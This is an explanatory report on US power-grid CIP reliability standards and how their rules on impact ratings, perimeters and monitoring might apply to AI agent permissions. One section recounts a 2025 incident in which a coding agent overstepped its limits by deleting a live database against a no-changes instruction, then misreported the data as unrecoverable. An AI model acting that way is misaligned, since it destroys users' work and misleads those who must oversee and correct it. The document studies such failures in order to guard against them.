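# Power-grid reliability standards as a model for AI agent permissions and audits

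## How grid reliability rules became mandatory, and what they might offer for AI agents

Companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage power grid in the United States must follow a common set of rules called the Reliability Standards. These cover both engineering, such as how far trees must stay from power lines, and security, such as who may log in to a control-room computer. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which is industry-funded, writes and enforces the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, must approve them before they take effect and can also enforce them itself. Canadian authorities have set up similar arrangements with NERC.

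The security rules are a separate group of standards called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP). They require a power company to identify which of its computers could harm the grid, put a boundary around them, limit who may operate them, and keep evidence that it did so. An organisation that gives AI agents access to its live systems faces much the same tasks. But Congress and NERC had power companies in mind, so it is an open question whether the same approach would work for agents. Any lesson for agents is an inference that depends on how well the two cases match.

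### From peer pressure to law

A fault in one company's part of the grid can black out its neighbours, so all the companies need to follow the same rules. Operators cannot store electricity cheaply in bulk, so generators must produce it at the moment it is used. Operators also cannot easily steer it, because current divides among all the available paths, and when one line fails, its load moves immediately to the others. Engineers therefore follow the N-1 criterion, which requires that the grid be able to lose any single element, even the one whose loss would do the most damage, without a cascade of further failures. After such a loss, operators have 30 minutes to get the grid ready to withstand another.

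The industry followed principles like these voluntarily for about four decades. Utilities began writing shared operating guides in 1962, and after the Great Northeast Blackout of 1965 the industry formed the National Electric Reliability Council, NERC's forerunner, in 1968. In *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, First and Faugust (2025), two FERC lawyers writing in their own names, say that only peer pressure and mutual self-interest gave these early rules force. As competition came to the power industry in the 1990s, two expert panels, one of the Council's own and one advising the Department of Energy, concluded that the rules would have to become mandatory. In February 1999, NERC's board approved draft legislation that borrowed heavily from the self-regulation of US stock exchanges. Several bills in Congress included the text, but none passed.

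On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio spread across an area with about 50 million people, in eight US states and the province of Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost ran from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon. The weather was hot but ordinary, and at 15:05 the system could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Over the next hour FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, lost three high-voltage lines because it had let trees grow too close to them. Its control-room computers had been failing since 14:14, and it had no procedure to make sure its operators knew. The regional coordinator responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy's area was relying partly on data that were not live. Another major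 line tripped at 16:05:57, and by 16:12 parts of the Northeast had broken up into separate electrical islands.

The investigators sorted the causes into four groups: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, its operators' ignorance of what was happening that afternoon, the trees, and weak support from the regional coordinators. They also reported seven violations of NERC's voluntary rules. For example, FirstEnergy had not restored the system to a safe state within the required 30 minutes and had not warned its neighbours. NERC had no authority to enforce its rules, and a company that failed an audit did not have to fix what the auditors had found.

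The first of the investigators' 46 recommendations was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. Thirteen others dealt with physical and cyber security, including one on controlling access to sensitive equipment. The investigators claimed only that clear and mandatory standards "might have averted the start of this blackout".

The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. First and Faugust note that the section used NERC's consensus text almost verbatim. The design had been ready since 1999, and the blackout created the political will to enact it.

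### Who does what

Section 215, titled "Electric reliability" in the U.S. Code, requires all users, owners and operators of the bulk power system to comply with reliability standards. It expressly covers cybersecurity but excludes local distribution, the low-voltage wires that run to homes. It does not authorize anyone to order new lines or power plants.

The statute allows FERC to certify a single organisation to write and enforce the standards, and in 2006 it certified NERC, an industry-funded body. This is supervised self-regulation, because FERC, a government agency, must approve the rules NERC writes. NERC drafts a standard and files it with FERC, which may approve it if it finds the standard just, reasonable and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise when making that decision. If FERC dislikes the draft, it sends it back. It can also order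 NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject, but section 215 does not let FERC write the text itself.

A note to the statute specifies that NERC is not a government agency. The law requires it to be independent of the companies it oversees but also to give them a fair say in choosing its directors. FERC provides one check on this industry-funded body by approving its budget and rules of procedure.

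NERC delegates most of the monitoring to Regional Entities. Two of the original eight have dissolved. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) lists the remaining six: the Midwest Reliability Organization, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, ReliabilityFirst, SERC, Texas RE and the Western Electricity Coordinating Council. The Regional Entities carry out most audits and receive companies' reports of their own violations. FERC has also led its own CIP audits every year since fiscal 2016.

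The registered entities, the companies on NERC's register, are at the bottom. A company has little choice about joining. NERC registers it by function, such as generator owner or transmission operator, in some cases only above a size threshold, and each standard names the functions it applies to. A catch-all clause lets NERC add any company it reasonably considers material to reliability, whatever its size. For most of the period the register held between 1,200 and 1,400 companies. According to First and Faugust, it recently passed 1,800, after FERC pushed to bring in the owners and operators of wind and solar plants. Deciding whom the rules bind is a continuing job because the technology on the grid keeps changing.

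### The parts of a Reliability Standard

Reliability Standards share a common structure, and CIP-004, which covers personnel and training, is a good example. It names the kinds of company that must comply, then sets out its requirements. The first, R1 in NERC's *CIP-004-8*, requires each company to put in place documented processes for a security awareness programme. A table breaks the requirement into parts and shows which systems each part applies to.

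The requirement comes with a measure, M1, which describes the evidence a company must be able to produce, starting with the written processes themselves. Further measures in the table give examples of acceptable evidence. According to the introduction to NERC's *CIP-004-7*, the previous version, the examples are not a complete list, so a company may prove its compliance in some other way. Pairing requirements with measures matters because a company that trains everyone but keeps no records can't show that it has served the rule's purpose.

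The standard also includes two ratings. The violation risk factor rates each requirement by how much a breach of it could endanger the grid; for R1 it is "Lower". The violation severity level rates a breach by how far the company fell short, so running an awareness programme late is less severe than never setting one up. Both ratings affect the size of any fine. They also go through the same approval as the rest of the standard. In Order No. 919, FERC (2026) approved them together with the text of eleven revised CIP standards.

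The CIP requirements mostly state a result and leave the method open. FERC (2026), in a supporting statement for the White House's Office of Management and Budget, describes them as specifying no technology or method of compliance. This makes them easier to adapt to AI agents than rules written for one make of firewall would be, but it also leaves room for a company and its auditor to disagree about what is enough.

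The family has fourteen members, and the table summarizes the purpose FERC gives for each in the same statement. A BES Cyber System is a group of computers whose failure or misuse would quickly harm the bulk electric system (BES), roughly the grid at 100 kilovolts and above.

| Standard | What a registered entity must do |
|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Identify its BES Cyber Systems and rate each by the harm its loss or misuse could do |
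| CIP-003 | Assign responsibility for security and set management controls |
| CIP-004 | Assess the risk posed by people with access, and train them |
| CIP-005 | Control electronic access through an electronic security perimeter |
| CIP-006 | Control physical access under a security plan |
| CIP-007 | Secure the systems themselves by technical and procedural means |
| CIP-008 | Plan how to report and respond to cyber incidents |
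| CIP-009 | Plan how to recover the functions that the systems perform |
| CIP-010 | Prevent and detect unauthorised changes; assess vulnerabilities |
| CIP-011 | Protect information about BES Cyber Systems |
| CIP-012 | Protect real-time data that pass between control centres |
| CIP-013 | Manage security risks from suppliers |
| CIP-014 | Protect the substations and control centres whose loss to a physical attack could set off a cascade |
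| CIP-015 | Monitor internal networks for unusual or unauthorised activity |

The last number in a full name such as CIP-004-8 is the version, and a standard can have more than one approved version at a time. CIP-003-9 took effect on April 1, 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter March 2026* (2026) to companies in its region. By then, FERC had also approved versions 10 and 11. Version 10 is one of the eleven revised standards in Order No. 919. Those standards become binding on July 1, 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), though a company may adopt them sooner.

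### Agents, permissions and a deleted database

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools, with limited human direction. A tool is any interface through which the software can act, such as a command line, a database connection or an email account. A permission lets a named person or agent take a defined kind of action on a defined system. For example, reading the orders database and deleting from it require separate permissions.

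Ordinary programs need permissions too, but an engineer can usually read the code and learn beforehand what the program will do with its access. An agent chooses its steps as it works and may take different steps for the same request on different days, so nobody can list them all in advance. People can still list everything the agent is able to reach, which makes its permissions the firmest available guide to what could go wrong. An instruction gives much weaker assurance, because a model told "Do not touch the live database" may not comply. A database that rejects the agent's credentials will block access whatever the model produces.

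In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without approval, but it deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin tried the restore function and got it back. Lemkin posted about the episode as it unfolded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted data from the live database, called this unacceptable, and said that Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

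The harm to one person's trial project was temporary and much smaller than that of the Ohio blackout, but Replit's remedy is instructive. An existing instruction had failed to stop the agent, so Replit changed what the agent could reach. A power engineer would recognise this approach, although Replit did not present it as borrowed from the grid. The two incidents are also loosely similar in that FirstEnergy's operators relied on alarms that had stopped working, and Lemkin relied for a while on the agent's own account of what it had done.

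### What there is to borrow

Efforts to govern AI agents could borrow the content of the grid's rules, the institution that makes them, or both. The content includes rating systems by the harm they could do, drawing boundaries around the dangerous ones, vetting whoever operates them, controlling changes and keeping evidence. A company could quickly add these practices to its own policies without anyone's permission. The institution is a form of supervised self-regulation, with a statute, a register and auditors. Because no company can adopt that alone, those who have proposed a version of it for AI are asking for a much larger change.

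The events of 2003 suggest that reliability needs both specific rules and an institution able to enforce them. FirstEnergy broke written rules on the 30-minute limit and on warning its neighbours, and nobody had the power to make it comply. Yet penalties alone would have done little about the trees. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force pointed out that NERC's standards did not define any requirements for managing vegetation, so an enforcer would have had only a general duty to cite. Even so, only one of the two may suit AI agents. The grid's practices might carry over well to an industry where a body like NERC could never work, or such a body might be sound but the CIP rules the wrong ones for it to enforce.

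Suppose a payments company runs 200 AI agents. Most of them answer customers, sort disputed charges or draft reports, and a mistake by one of these would typically lead to a refund and an apology. One agent manages the servers that approve card payments. It has permission to restart those servers and to change their configuration while they are live. A needless restart might stop payments for a few minutes, but a bad configuration could stop them for hours or let through payments that should fail, and staff might not notice until complaints arrived. The company has to decide who may expand this agent's permissions, what records would let an outsider check its conduct, and whether it needs stricter treatment than the other 199. The company cannot decide alone whether any outsider should have the right to check, or whose rules the outsider should apply.

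## Deciding which systems are critical

A payments company that put all 200 of its agents under its strictest controls would spend most of the effort on agents whose worst mistake is a wrong refund. Power companies have the same problem with their computers, and they use the CIP-002 standard to rate them. The other CIP standards depend on these ratings. Most of their requirements don't apply to a system rated low, and a system that the company never identifies may get no protection at all.

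### When companies chose their own method

The first version, CIP-002-1, required each company to identify its Critical Assets, meaning the plants, substations and other facilities whose loss would affect the reliability of the grid. The company then listed its Critical Cyber Assets, the computers that supported those facilities. It had to use a "risk-based assessment" but could design its own, and a company that found no Critical Assets had little more to do. When FERC approved the standards, it found that they left companies significant discretion and therefore directed NERC to add an outside review of the lists, as it recalled in a letter about the first results (FERC, 2009).

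Michael Assante (2009), then NERC's chief security officer, summarized what companies had reported for the second half of 2008 in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*, a letter to the industry dated April 7, 2009. Only 31% of separate companies reported at least one Critical Asset, and 23% reported a Critical Cyber Asset. These totals did not surprise Assante, because most of the smaller companies on NERC's register own nothing of the highest priority. The breakdown by role was more worrying. Only 29% of generation owners and operators reported a Critical Asset, as did fewer than 63% of transmission owners, the companies that own high-voltage lines.

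Assante thought that many companies had carried over a habit from ordinary grid planning, where the N-1 criterion leads engineers to consider single failures. Few elements look critical if they fail one at a time, but an intruder can attack many at once. An intruder can also misuse equipment instead of disabling it, for example by operating every protective device in one or several substations at the same time.

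In the letter, Assante also criticised companies because they seemed to have assumed that nothing was critical and then added items to the list. He suggested a "rule out" approach, in which every asset counts as critical until the company shows otherwise. He did not accuse anyone of bad faith, but a company that named no critical assets avoided the cost of protecting any.

### Fixed thresholds

NERC then removed the choice of method. Its draft *CIP-002-8* (2024) lists the steps in a version history. Version 2 dropped an allowance for "reasonable business judgment" in 2009. Version 4, which NERC's board approved in January 2011, added specific criteria for what was critical. Version 5, which FERC approved in November 2013, replaced the Critical Cyber Asset with the BES Cyber System. Version 5 is still in force, with small corrections.

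A company now begins by identifying its BES Cyber Assets, the computers whose failure, degradation or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. The 15 minutes start when the fault or attack takes effect, so a computer qualifies even if malicious code sits idle on it for a year before tripping a generator in seconds. The company may not exclude a computer because it has a backup. NERC explains in the draft that redundancy does not remove a security weakness. An attacker who can break into one machine can probably break into its backup too.

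The company then groups these computers into BES Cyber Systems. It may treat a whole plant's controls as one system, which is hard to monitor, or divide them into several, which creates more paperwork.

Finally, the company gives each system an impact rating according to the facility it serves. The main criteria in the current version are these:

| Impact rating | Systems that receive it |
|---|---|
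| High | Those at control centres that oversee a whole region, balance 3,000 MW or more of generation, or run certain medium-rated facilities, such as a 1,500 MW plant or a 500 kV line |
| Medium | Those that serve a plant of 1,500 MW or more, transmission equipment at 500 kV or above, a well-connected substation between 200 and 499 kV, or a control centre for generators that total 1,500 MW or more |
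| Low | All other BES Cyber Systems at control centres, substations, plants and certain other facilities |

A points system measures how well connected a substation is. Each line between 200 and 299 kV scores 700, and each line between 300 and 499 kV scores 1,300. A substation rates medium if it connects to at least three others and its lines total more than 3,000 points. Four 230 kV lines total 2,800, so the substation rates low, and a fifth raises it to medium.

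A plant with three 510 MW generating units can produce 1,530 MW, and a plant with three 490 MW units can produce 1,470 MW. At the larger plant, a BES Cyber System rates medium only if it could affect at least 1,500 MW within 15 minutes, which means affecting all three units. A shared fuel controller might do so, but the controls for a single unit could affect only 510 MW, so they rate low. Every BES Cyber System at the smaller plant rates low, assuming that no other criterion applies.

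Under a fixed threshold, the 60 MW difference between the plants determines whether the fuel controller needs the stricter protection, even though it matters little physically. But an auditor can check the rating from a few engineering figures, and the owner of a 1,600 MW plant can no longer argue that its own method found nothing critical.

A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The owner of the first plant could split the shared fuel controller into three separate ones, so that no system there would be rated medium. This makes the grid safer only if the controllers are really separate, so that an intruder would have to break into all three to stop the plant. According to *FERC Staff Report Offers Lessons Learned from 2024 CIP Audits*, a summary of that year's findings, auditors found gaps in how companies had segmented their control centres.

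The thresholds are still changing. In March 2026 FERC approved CIP-002-8, which changes how control centres for transmission lines are rated. At present, any such centre that a transmission operator uses for its duties is rated at least medium. Under the new version, a centre scores points for the lines it monitors and controls, and one with 6,000 points or fewer can be rated low. NERC tested that threshold on 22 companies on either side of it and found no effect on the grid that would justify a medium rating for their centres.

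CIP-002-8 also comes with a new definition of a control centre, meant to end confusion between the ability to control equipment and the authority to do so. A company that owns transmission lines will count as having a control centre if it can operate them remotely at two or more locations, even if another company is formally responsible for operating them. CIP-002-8 cannot take effect before CIP-002-7, which becomes binding in July 2028.

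### What a low rating still requires

Most BES Cyber Systems are low impact. A company must list the sites that contain them, but not each individual system. CIP-003 sets their minimum protection. The company must keep its staff aware of security, control physical access, allow only necessary electronic access and have a plan for responding to incidents. It must also guard against malicious code on laptops and memory sticks that people connect temporarily, and control remote access by vendors. The standards for high and medium impact systems require much more, including individual vetting of staff and detailed records of each system's configuration.

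Assante described the problem with this arrangement in 2009. One low-impact site matters little, but an attacker who used the same weakness at fifty of them could do as much damage as by seizing a large control centre. NERC examined that risk in a 2022 review, which led to CIP-003-11. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved the standard on March 19, 2026. The standard adds three controls for low-impact systems that outsiders can reach over a network. Companies must authenticate remote users, protect passwords and other credentials in transit, and detect malicious traffic in either direction. The existing duty to detect such traffic covers only vendors' connections.

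Two members of the public asked FERC to require more. Tammer Haddad objected that a company would have to detect an intruder but would have no new duty to respond. Michael Ravnitzky wanted explicit protection against lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one compromised machine to reach others. FERC declined to add conditions, replying that companies must already have response plans for low-impact systems and that the new controls would make lateral movement harder. It estimated that the paperwork would cost 1,673 US companies about $25 million over three years, or roughly $15,000 each.

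In CIP-003-11, NERC raises the minimum security requirements for all low-impact sites, instead of moving some of them up to medium impact, to address the risk that an attacker could compromise many small sites together. No one has to predict which sites an attacker would combine, but the cost also falls on companies whose sites may never matter to such an attack.

### Failures that auditors found in 2026

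FERC staff published their latest lessons from CIP audits on October 13, 2026. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an account by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises power companies, reports that most of what the auditors examined met the requirements. Two of the three lessons concern CIP-002, and the third concerns access through AI tools.

In the first set of failures, solar, wind and battery plants were selling power before anyone had rated their computers. Such plants often open in stages. NERC expects the owner to register once the capacity in commercial operation crosses the threshold for the bulk electric system. For most of these plants, the threshold is 75 megavolt-amperes (roughly 75 MW) connected at 100 kV or more. Several owners had planned to register only after every stage was complete. One ran its plant above the threshold for more than a year before registering. Other owners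 had already registered but had not applied the rating criteria to their new equipment.

The second failure involved control centres that served several companies. In one arrangement, an unregistered parent company monitored and controlled generation for several registered generator operators, and in another, a shared contractor did. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* explains that the combined generation met the medium criteria, while each operator rated its own systems low. None of the operators had a process for counting the total. In a hypothetical case, four operators with 500 MW each would all be far below the 1,500 MW threshold, but someone who broke into their shared contractor's control room would have access to 2,000 MW.

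Auditors have seen versions of this problem for years. In its 2017 lessons, FERC said that a generation control centre must count all the capacity it runs, including plants too small to belong to the bulk electric system (quoted in *GOP only Control Centers*, a presentation by WECC, the western Regional Entity). In 2025 FERC staff again had to tell companies to consider distributed energy resources, which are small local sources, when rating control centres, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). The repetition suggests that companies find the 1,500 MW threshold easier to apply than the rule about which generation counts toward it, even though both are clear.

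### Rating agents by what they can reach

CIP-002 contains no rules for AI agents, so applying it to them is an analogy. Its most useful feature is probably that a company rates a computer by the equipment it can affect, regardless of the quality of its software or the odds that it will fail. An organisation could likewise rate an agent by what its permissions allow, regardless of how capable the model is or how clean the agent's record is, because an agent that has worked well for six months can still delete a database.

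The new definition of a control centre supports the same approach. Suppose the payments company tells its server agent only to restart machines, but the agent's credentials would also let it change their configuration. The company should rate the agent on its ability to make configuration changes, even though it has no authority to make them.

A rating for agents would also need to measure whether anyone can undo the harm, which CIP-002 does not. The company can reverse a bad configuration once it knows about it, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster, and it cannot recall a customer file that an agent has emailed to a stranger. Backups should count only if the agent cannot reach them. A copy that the same credentials can delete should be ignored, just as NERC tells companies to ignore a redundant computer.

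The 15-minute test is harder to apply to AI agents. Software acts so quickly that almost any agent able to change a live system could do damage within 15 minutes, so the test would classify nearly all of them as critical. It would also miss slow harm. An agent that put small errors into customer accounts for two months might do more damage than one that stopped payments for ten minutes.

On the grid, the test in effect picks out computers whose failure leaves people little time to step in. The nearest equivalent for agents would compare how long an action takes to cause serious harm with how long the organisation takes to notice and stop it. Suppose a bad configuration starts blocking card payments within one minute, staff learn of it from complaints after 40 minutes, and they need ten more to reverse it. The harm then lasts 49 minutes. By contrast, a wrong figure in a draft report does nothing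 until someone reads the draft, and that person may catch it.

The grid's approach would count time from when an agent's job executes, not from when the agent schedules it. If an agent scheduled a faulty job three weeks ahead, the company could not count those weeks as time to find it.

This comparison has a weakness, because each company would estimate its own response time. An optimistic company could rate most of its agents low, much as companies named few Critical Assets in 2008. A rule-maker could prevent that by fixing a response time for a whole industry, say one hour for payments, or by accepting only times a company had achieved in a drill. Either would be cruder than an honest estimate but easier to audit.

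For the payments company, the ratings might look like this:

| Agent | Worst action it could take | Time to serious harm | Can the company undo it? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report drafter | Put a wrong figure in a draft | A day or more | Yes | Low |
| Refund agent | Issue false refunds of up to $500 each | Minutes | In part | Low by itself |
| Server agent | Put a bad configuration on live payment servers | About a minute | The configuration, yes; fraudulent payments, perhaps not | High |

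### How low-rated agents add up

Suppose 120 of the company's agents can each issue a refund of up to $500 every ten seconds without approval. In 15 minutes, one agent could issue 90 refunds, worth up to $45,000. If the company rates an agent as critical when that agent could cost it $1 million in 15 minutes, every refund agent gets a low rating. Together, though, the 120 agents could cost the company $5.4 million, and 23 of them could exceed the $1 million threshold.

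Whether to add the agents up depends on whether they could fail together. The sum would mean little for 120 human clerks, who are unlikely to all make the same mistake in the same 15 minutes. But the agents may share a model, a set of instructions and a refund tool. A faulty update, or a malicious instruction hidden in a document they all read, could then affect them all at once. Assante made the same distinction between random equipment failures, which planners can study one by one, and an attack that exploits a common weakness.

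CIP-002's rule for large plants offers a practical answer by giving a medium rating only to shared systems that can affect at least 1,500 MW. Similarly, the payments company could give its high rating to the refund tool, the instructions and the model update process that its 120 refund agents share, without treating the agents themselves as critical. It could also cap total refunds inside the tool at, say, $300,000 every 15 minutes. The agents together could not exceed that limit, provided none of them had permission to change it.

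Dividing a power plant's controls takes engineering work, but a developer can split one agent with ten permissions into five agents with two each in an afternoon. If each agent were rated separately, all five might rate low even though they could pass work to one another and do everything the original could. A threshold for agents would therefore have to apply to the combined reach of all agents under common control.

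A single company can do this calculation for its own agents, but not for a supplier that runs similar agents for 50 payments companies, because each customer sees only its own share. The four generator operators and their contractor are in the same position. Someone would need to see across all the customers, and the rules would have to cover the supplier, whereas the grid rules did not cover the parent company in FERC's audit.

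### When to rate again

CIP-002 requires a company to review its ratings at least once every 15 calendar months and to have a senior manager approve them. A power plant seldom changes much between reviews, but an agent's reach can change in the minute it takes to grant a new permission. The solar and wind owners who waited for their final stage show how reviews can miss growth that happens in stages. An agent might start with read-only access in January, gain the right to change records in March and reach all customers in December. The company should rate it again in March, when it can first do harm, even if everyone still calls it a pilot.

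Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, proposes a list of events that should prompt a power company to revisit a decision about an AI tool: new permissions, newly connected systems, a different model version, changes to the points where a person must approve an action, and features that a vendor turns on without being asked. The vendor's changes are the hardest to catch because nobody at the customer has to request them. Ampyx argues that the company should also ask whether any such change affects the tool's CIP-002 rating. FERC has not required this, but the list would suit agents in other industries with few changes.

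### A scale based on autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At the first level, the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At the second, the user is a collaborator who shares the work, and at the third, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice. At the fourth, the user is an approver who steps in only for risky or previously specified decisions. At the fifth, the user is an observer who can watch the agent and shut it off. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability and where it operates.

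The two scales can rank the same agents in opposite order. A report drafter that works all night without supervision is at the fifth level of autonomy, but its mistakes do little harm. The server agent might ask a person to approve each configuration change, which puts it at the fourth level, yet it can stop every card payment the company handles. An organisation that reserved its strictest checks for the most autonomous agents would check the report drafter more strictly than the server agent, which can do more harm.

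Human approval is better treated as a protection than as a reason for a lower rating. Under CIP-002, a control centre does not get a lower rating for having skilled operators. An approver may be tired or may click through the hundredth request of the day, and the company can later remove the approval step without changing the agent's permissions. After setting the impact ratings, the company can use the autonomy scale to decide how much freedom to allow at each rating. It might let low-rated agents run at the fifth level and limit high-rated ones to the third or fourth.

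Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue an "autonomy certificate" setting the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. The certifier would still need a way to judge how dangerous those surroundings are, and rating systems by their impact could provide one.

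## Putting an electronic boundary around critical systems

Once a power company has rated a system high or medium impact, the CIP-005 standard requires it to control the network connections to that system. Similarly, the payments company has a rating showing that its server agent could stop card payments, but it still has to decide which connections the agent may make or accept.

### What the perimeter does

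An electronic security perimeter is a logical border around a network of BES Cyber Systems. Software settings define the border, so two computers in the same rack can be on opposite sides of it. Systems need a perimeter if they use a routable protocol, such as the Internet Protocol, whose addresses let messages pass from one network to another. A controller whose only connection is a serial cable to a nearby sensor doesn't need one.

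Most of NERC's *CIP-005-8*, the version due in 2028, repeats rules companies already follow. The electronic perimeter must protect high and medium impact systems and any other device on the same network. An office printer on a control network needs protection too, because an intruder could use it to reach the other machines on that network.

Traffic crosses the perimeter at an access point, usually a port on a firewall. The company permits only the communications it needs, records the reason for each and blocks everything else. For example, it might allow the regional coordinator's computer to request line readings from one data server because the coordinator needs them to watch for overloads. An auditor can compare the firewall's settings with the recorded reasons. A missing reason is itself a violation, though the standard treats it as less severe than letting unneeded traffic through.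 The rule exempts the time-sensitive signals of protection systems, which must cut off a faulty line in a fraction of a second.

Control centres must also detect known or suspected malicious traffic entering or leaving the perimeter. If a control centre's perimeter covers two buildings, the company must encrypt the link between them or physically guard the cable.

### One engineer's session

Suppose an engineer at home has to correct a setting on a control-centre server at 2 a.m. CIP-005 does not allow the engineer's laptop to connect to the server directly. The session goes through these steps:

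1. The laptop opens an encrypted connection to an intermediate system, a computer that stands between outside users and the control network.
2. The engineer logs in with at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a token. A user name does not count as proof.
3. From the intermediate system, the engineer opens a second connection to the server. Typically the laptop now sends only keystrokes and mouse movements and receives a picture of the screen.
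4. The second connection reaches the perimeter, where the access point lets it through only if it matches a permitted entry.
5. The engineer logs in to the server and changes the setting.

Other rules cover whether this engineer should have an account. If the engineer works for a vendor, the company must also be able to see that the session is active and cut it off. For the systems that manage logins and door locks, the company must also control whether a vendor it has cut off can reconnect.

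Malicious software on the laptop cannot search the control network for weak machines, and a thief who has only the password cannot get in. But none of these steps checks whether the new setting is correct, so an authorised engineer who types 500 instead of 50 passes them all.

### Why FERC wanted monitoring inside the boundary

In December 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had broken into SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and added malicious code to its ordinary updates. Customers installed the updates, which gave the attackers remote access to their networks. Perimeter controls did not help because the code came from a supplier the customers already trusted.

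FERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring for High and Medium Impact Bulk Electric System* (2023) used this attack to show a gap in the CIP standards, which required companies to monitor network traffic only at the access points, and only for control centres. An intruder who got past those points could move from machine to machine, gain administrator rights and run code without anyone noticing. An employee who already had administrator rights could also move between machines and run code unnoticed, then delete the logs.

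FERC ordered NERC to write a standard for monitoring inside the perimeter. FERC wanted companies to record what normal traffic looks like, detect unauthorised connections, devices and software, and keep logs that an intruder could not easily erase. Comparing traffic with a normal baseline suits control networks because the same machines exchange the same kinds of message all day. If a server that normally contacts three controllers suddenly contacts forty, the company should investigate.

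NERC responded with CIP-015-1, which FERC approved in June 2025. It requires companies to detect and evaluate unusual activity on networks within the perimeter, retain the related data and protect it from tampering. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) nevertheless found the standard too narrow, because it left out the login servers and door-access systems that sit outside the perimeter and control entry to it. An intruder who takes over a login server can enter as a trusted user. FERC cited a test in which a team from the US cybersecurity agency CISA did roughly this at one organisation, where poor network monitoring helped the team avoid detection.

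Five trade associations opposed the extension. They argued that money and skilled staff were short, that companies might need separate tools inside and outside the perimeter, and that the extra false alarms would wear out the people who had to read them. They asked for a feasibility study first. The concern about false alarms is serious, because monitoring is useful only if staff can pick out a real intrusion. FERC ordered the extension anyway, but clarified that it would cover only the login and door systems and certain network segments connected to them, not a company's whole network.

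NERC's board adopted the wider standard, CIP-015-2, on June 17, 2026, according to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026), a notice from Ontario's grid operator. FERC approved it on August 10 in an uncontested two-page order. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* (2026) sets out the dates:

| Date | What companies must monitor |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2028 | Networks inside the perimeter, for high impact systems and for medium impact systems at control centres that outsiders can reach over a network |
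| October 1, 2029 | Login and door-access systems for those control centres |
| October 1, 2030 | Networks inside the perimeter for the remaining medium impact systems that outsiders can reach |
| October 1, 2031 | Login and door-access systems for those remaining systems |

### When a computer is no longer a box

A perimeter is easiest to draw when each system runs on its own machine. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP)* (2025) notes that the older CIP standards assumed this arrangement. With virtualization, one physical server can run dozens of virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. A program called a hypervisor divides the server's processors and memory among them, and operators can move a virtual machine to another server while it is running. This sharing and movement make it hard to say which physical machines are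 inside the perimeter.

The eleven revised standards in FERC's Order No. 919 of March 2026 deal with this problem. They now require a system to be "protected by" a perimeter rather than "inside" one. A company may keep its existing firewalls or use policies attached to the virtual machines themselves, and no company has to virtualize its systems. FERC estimated that 400 companies would each spend about $49,000 updating their compliance documents.

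The revised standards also require companies to protect the shared equipment. Anyone who reaches a hypervisor's management interface, the control panel for the whole server, may be able to reconfigure every virtual machine on it. NERC therefore requires companies to limit the network connections that can reach such interfaces. It also prohibits an intermediate system from sharing processors or memory with the high and medium impact systems behind it, because one virtual machine can sometimes affect another on the same hardware without sending any traffic across the network.

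*Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that a configuration error on shared equipment can do more damage than the same error on one machine, and that companies may find it harder to keep a full inventory of what they run. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, asked FERC to address cloud computing as well, where the shared hardware belongs to a supplier. FERC replied that this was outside the scope of the proceeding. The rule therefore leaves open how to handle a supplier's shared hardware, and the many organisations that reach their AI models through a supplier's cloud would have to decide that for themselves.

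### An exception that companies could grant themselves

Some equipment cannot do what the standards require. Industry groups gave FERC the examples of satellite clocks and control panels for electronic door locks. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells and transmits power, added that replacing old equipment at once could break the equipment's links to other systems the grid needs.

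Since 2008, a company in this position has had to apply for a technical feasibility exception. The company must explain why it cannot comply, propose another protection, plan how to end the exception, and then wait for approval. Utilities complained that the process was slow. They had to seek approval again even to add one more device of a type already covered.

NERC proposed to drop the application for an exception and write the words "per system capability" into the requirements. A company that could show that a system could not perform a required action would choose its own equally effective protection, keep a record and show it to auditors if they asked. The phrase replaces the old exception in nine requirements and appears in six that previously had none. In CIP-005-8, it qualifies all the rules on remote access to control systems, including the one on multi-factor login.

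FERC worried that companies would grant themselves exceptions with little oversight, and that it and NERC would know only about the ones auditors happened to find. NERC answered that a company that took an exception would still have to meet the security goal by other means. FERC pointed out that this requirement appeared in NERC's filings but not in the standards, the glossary or the rules of procedure.

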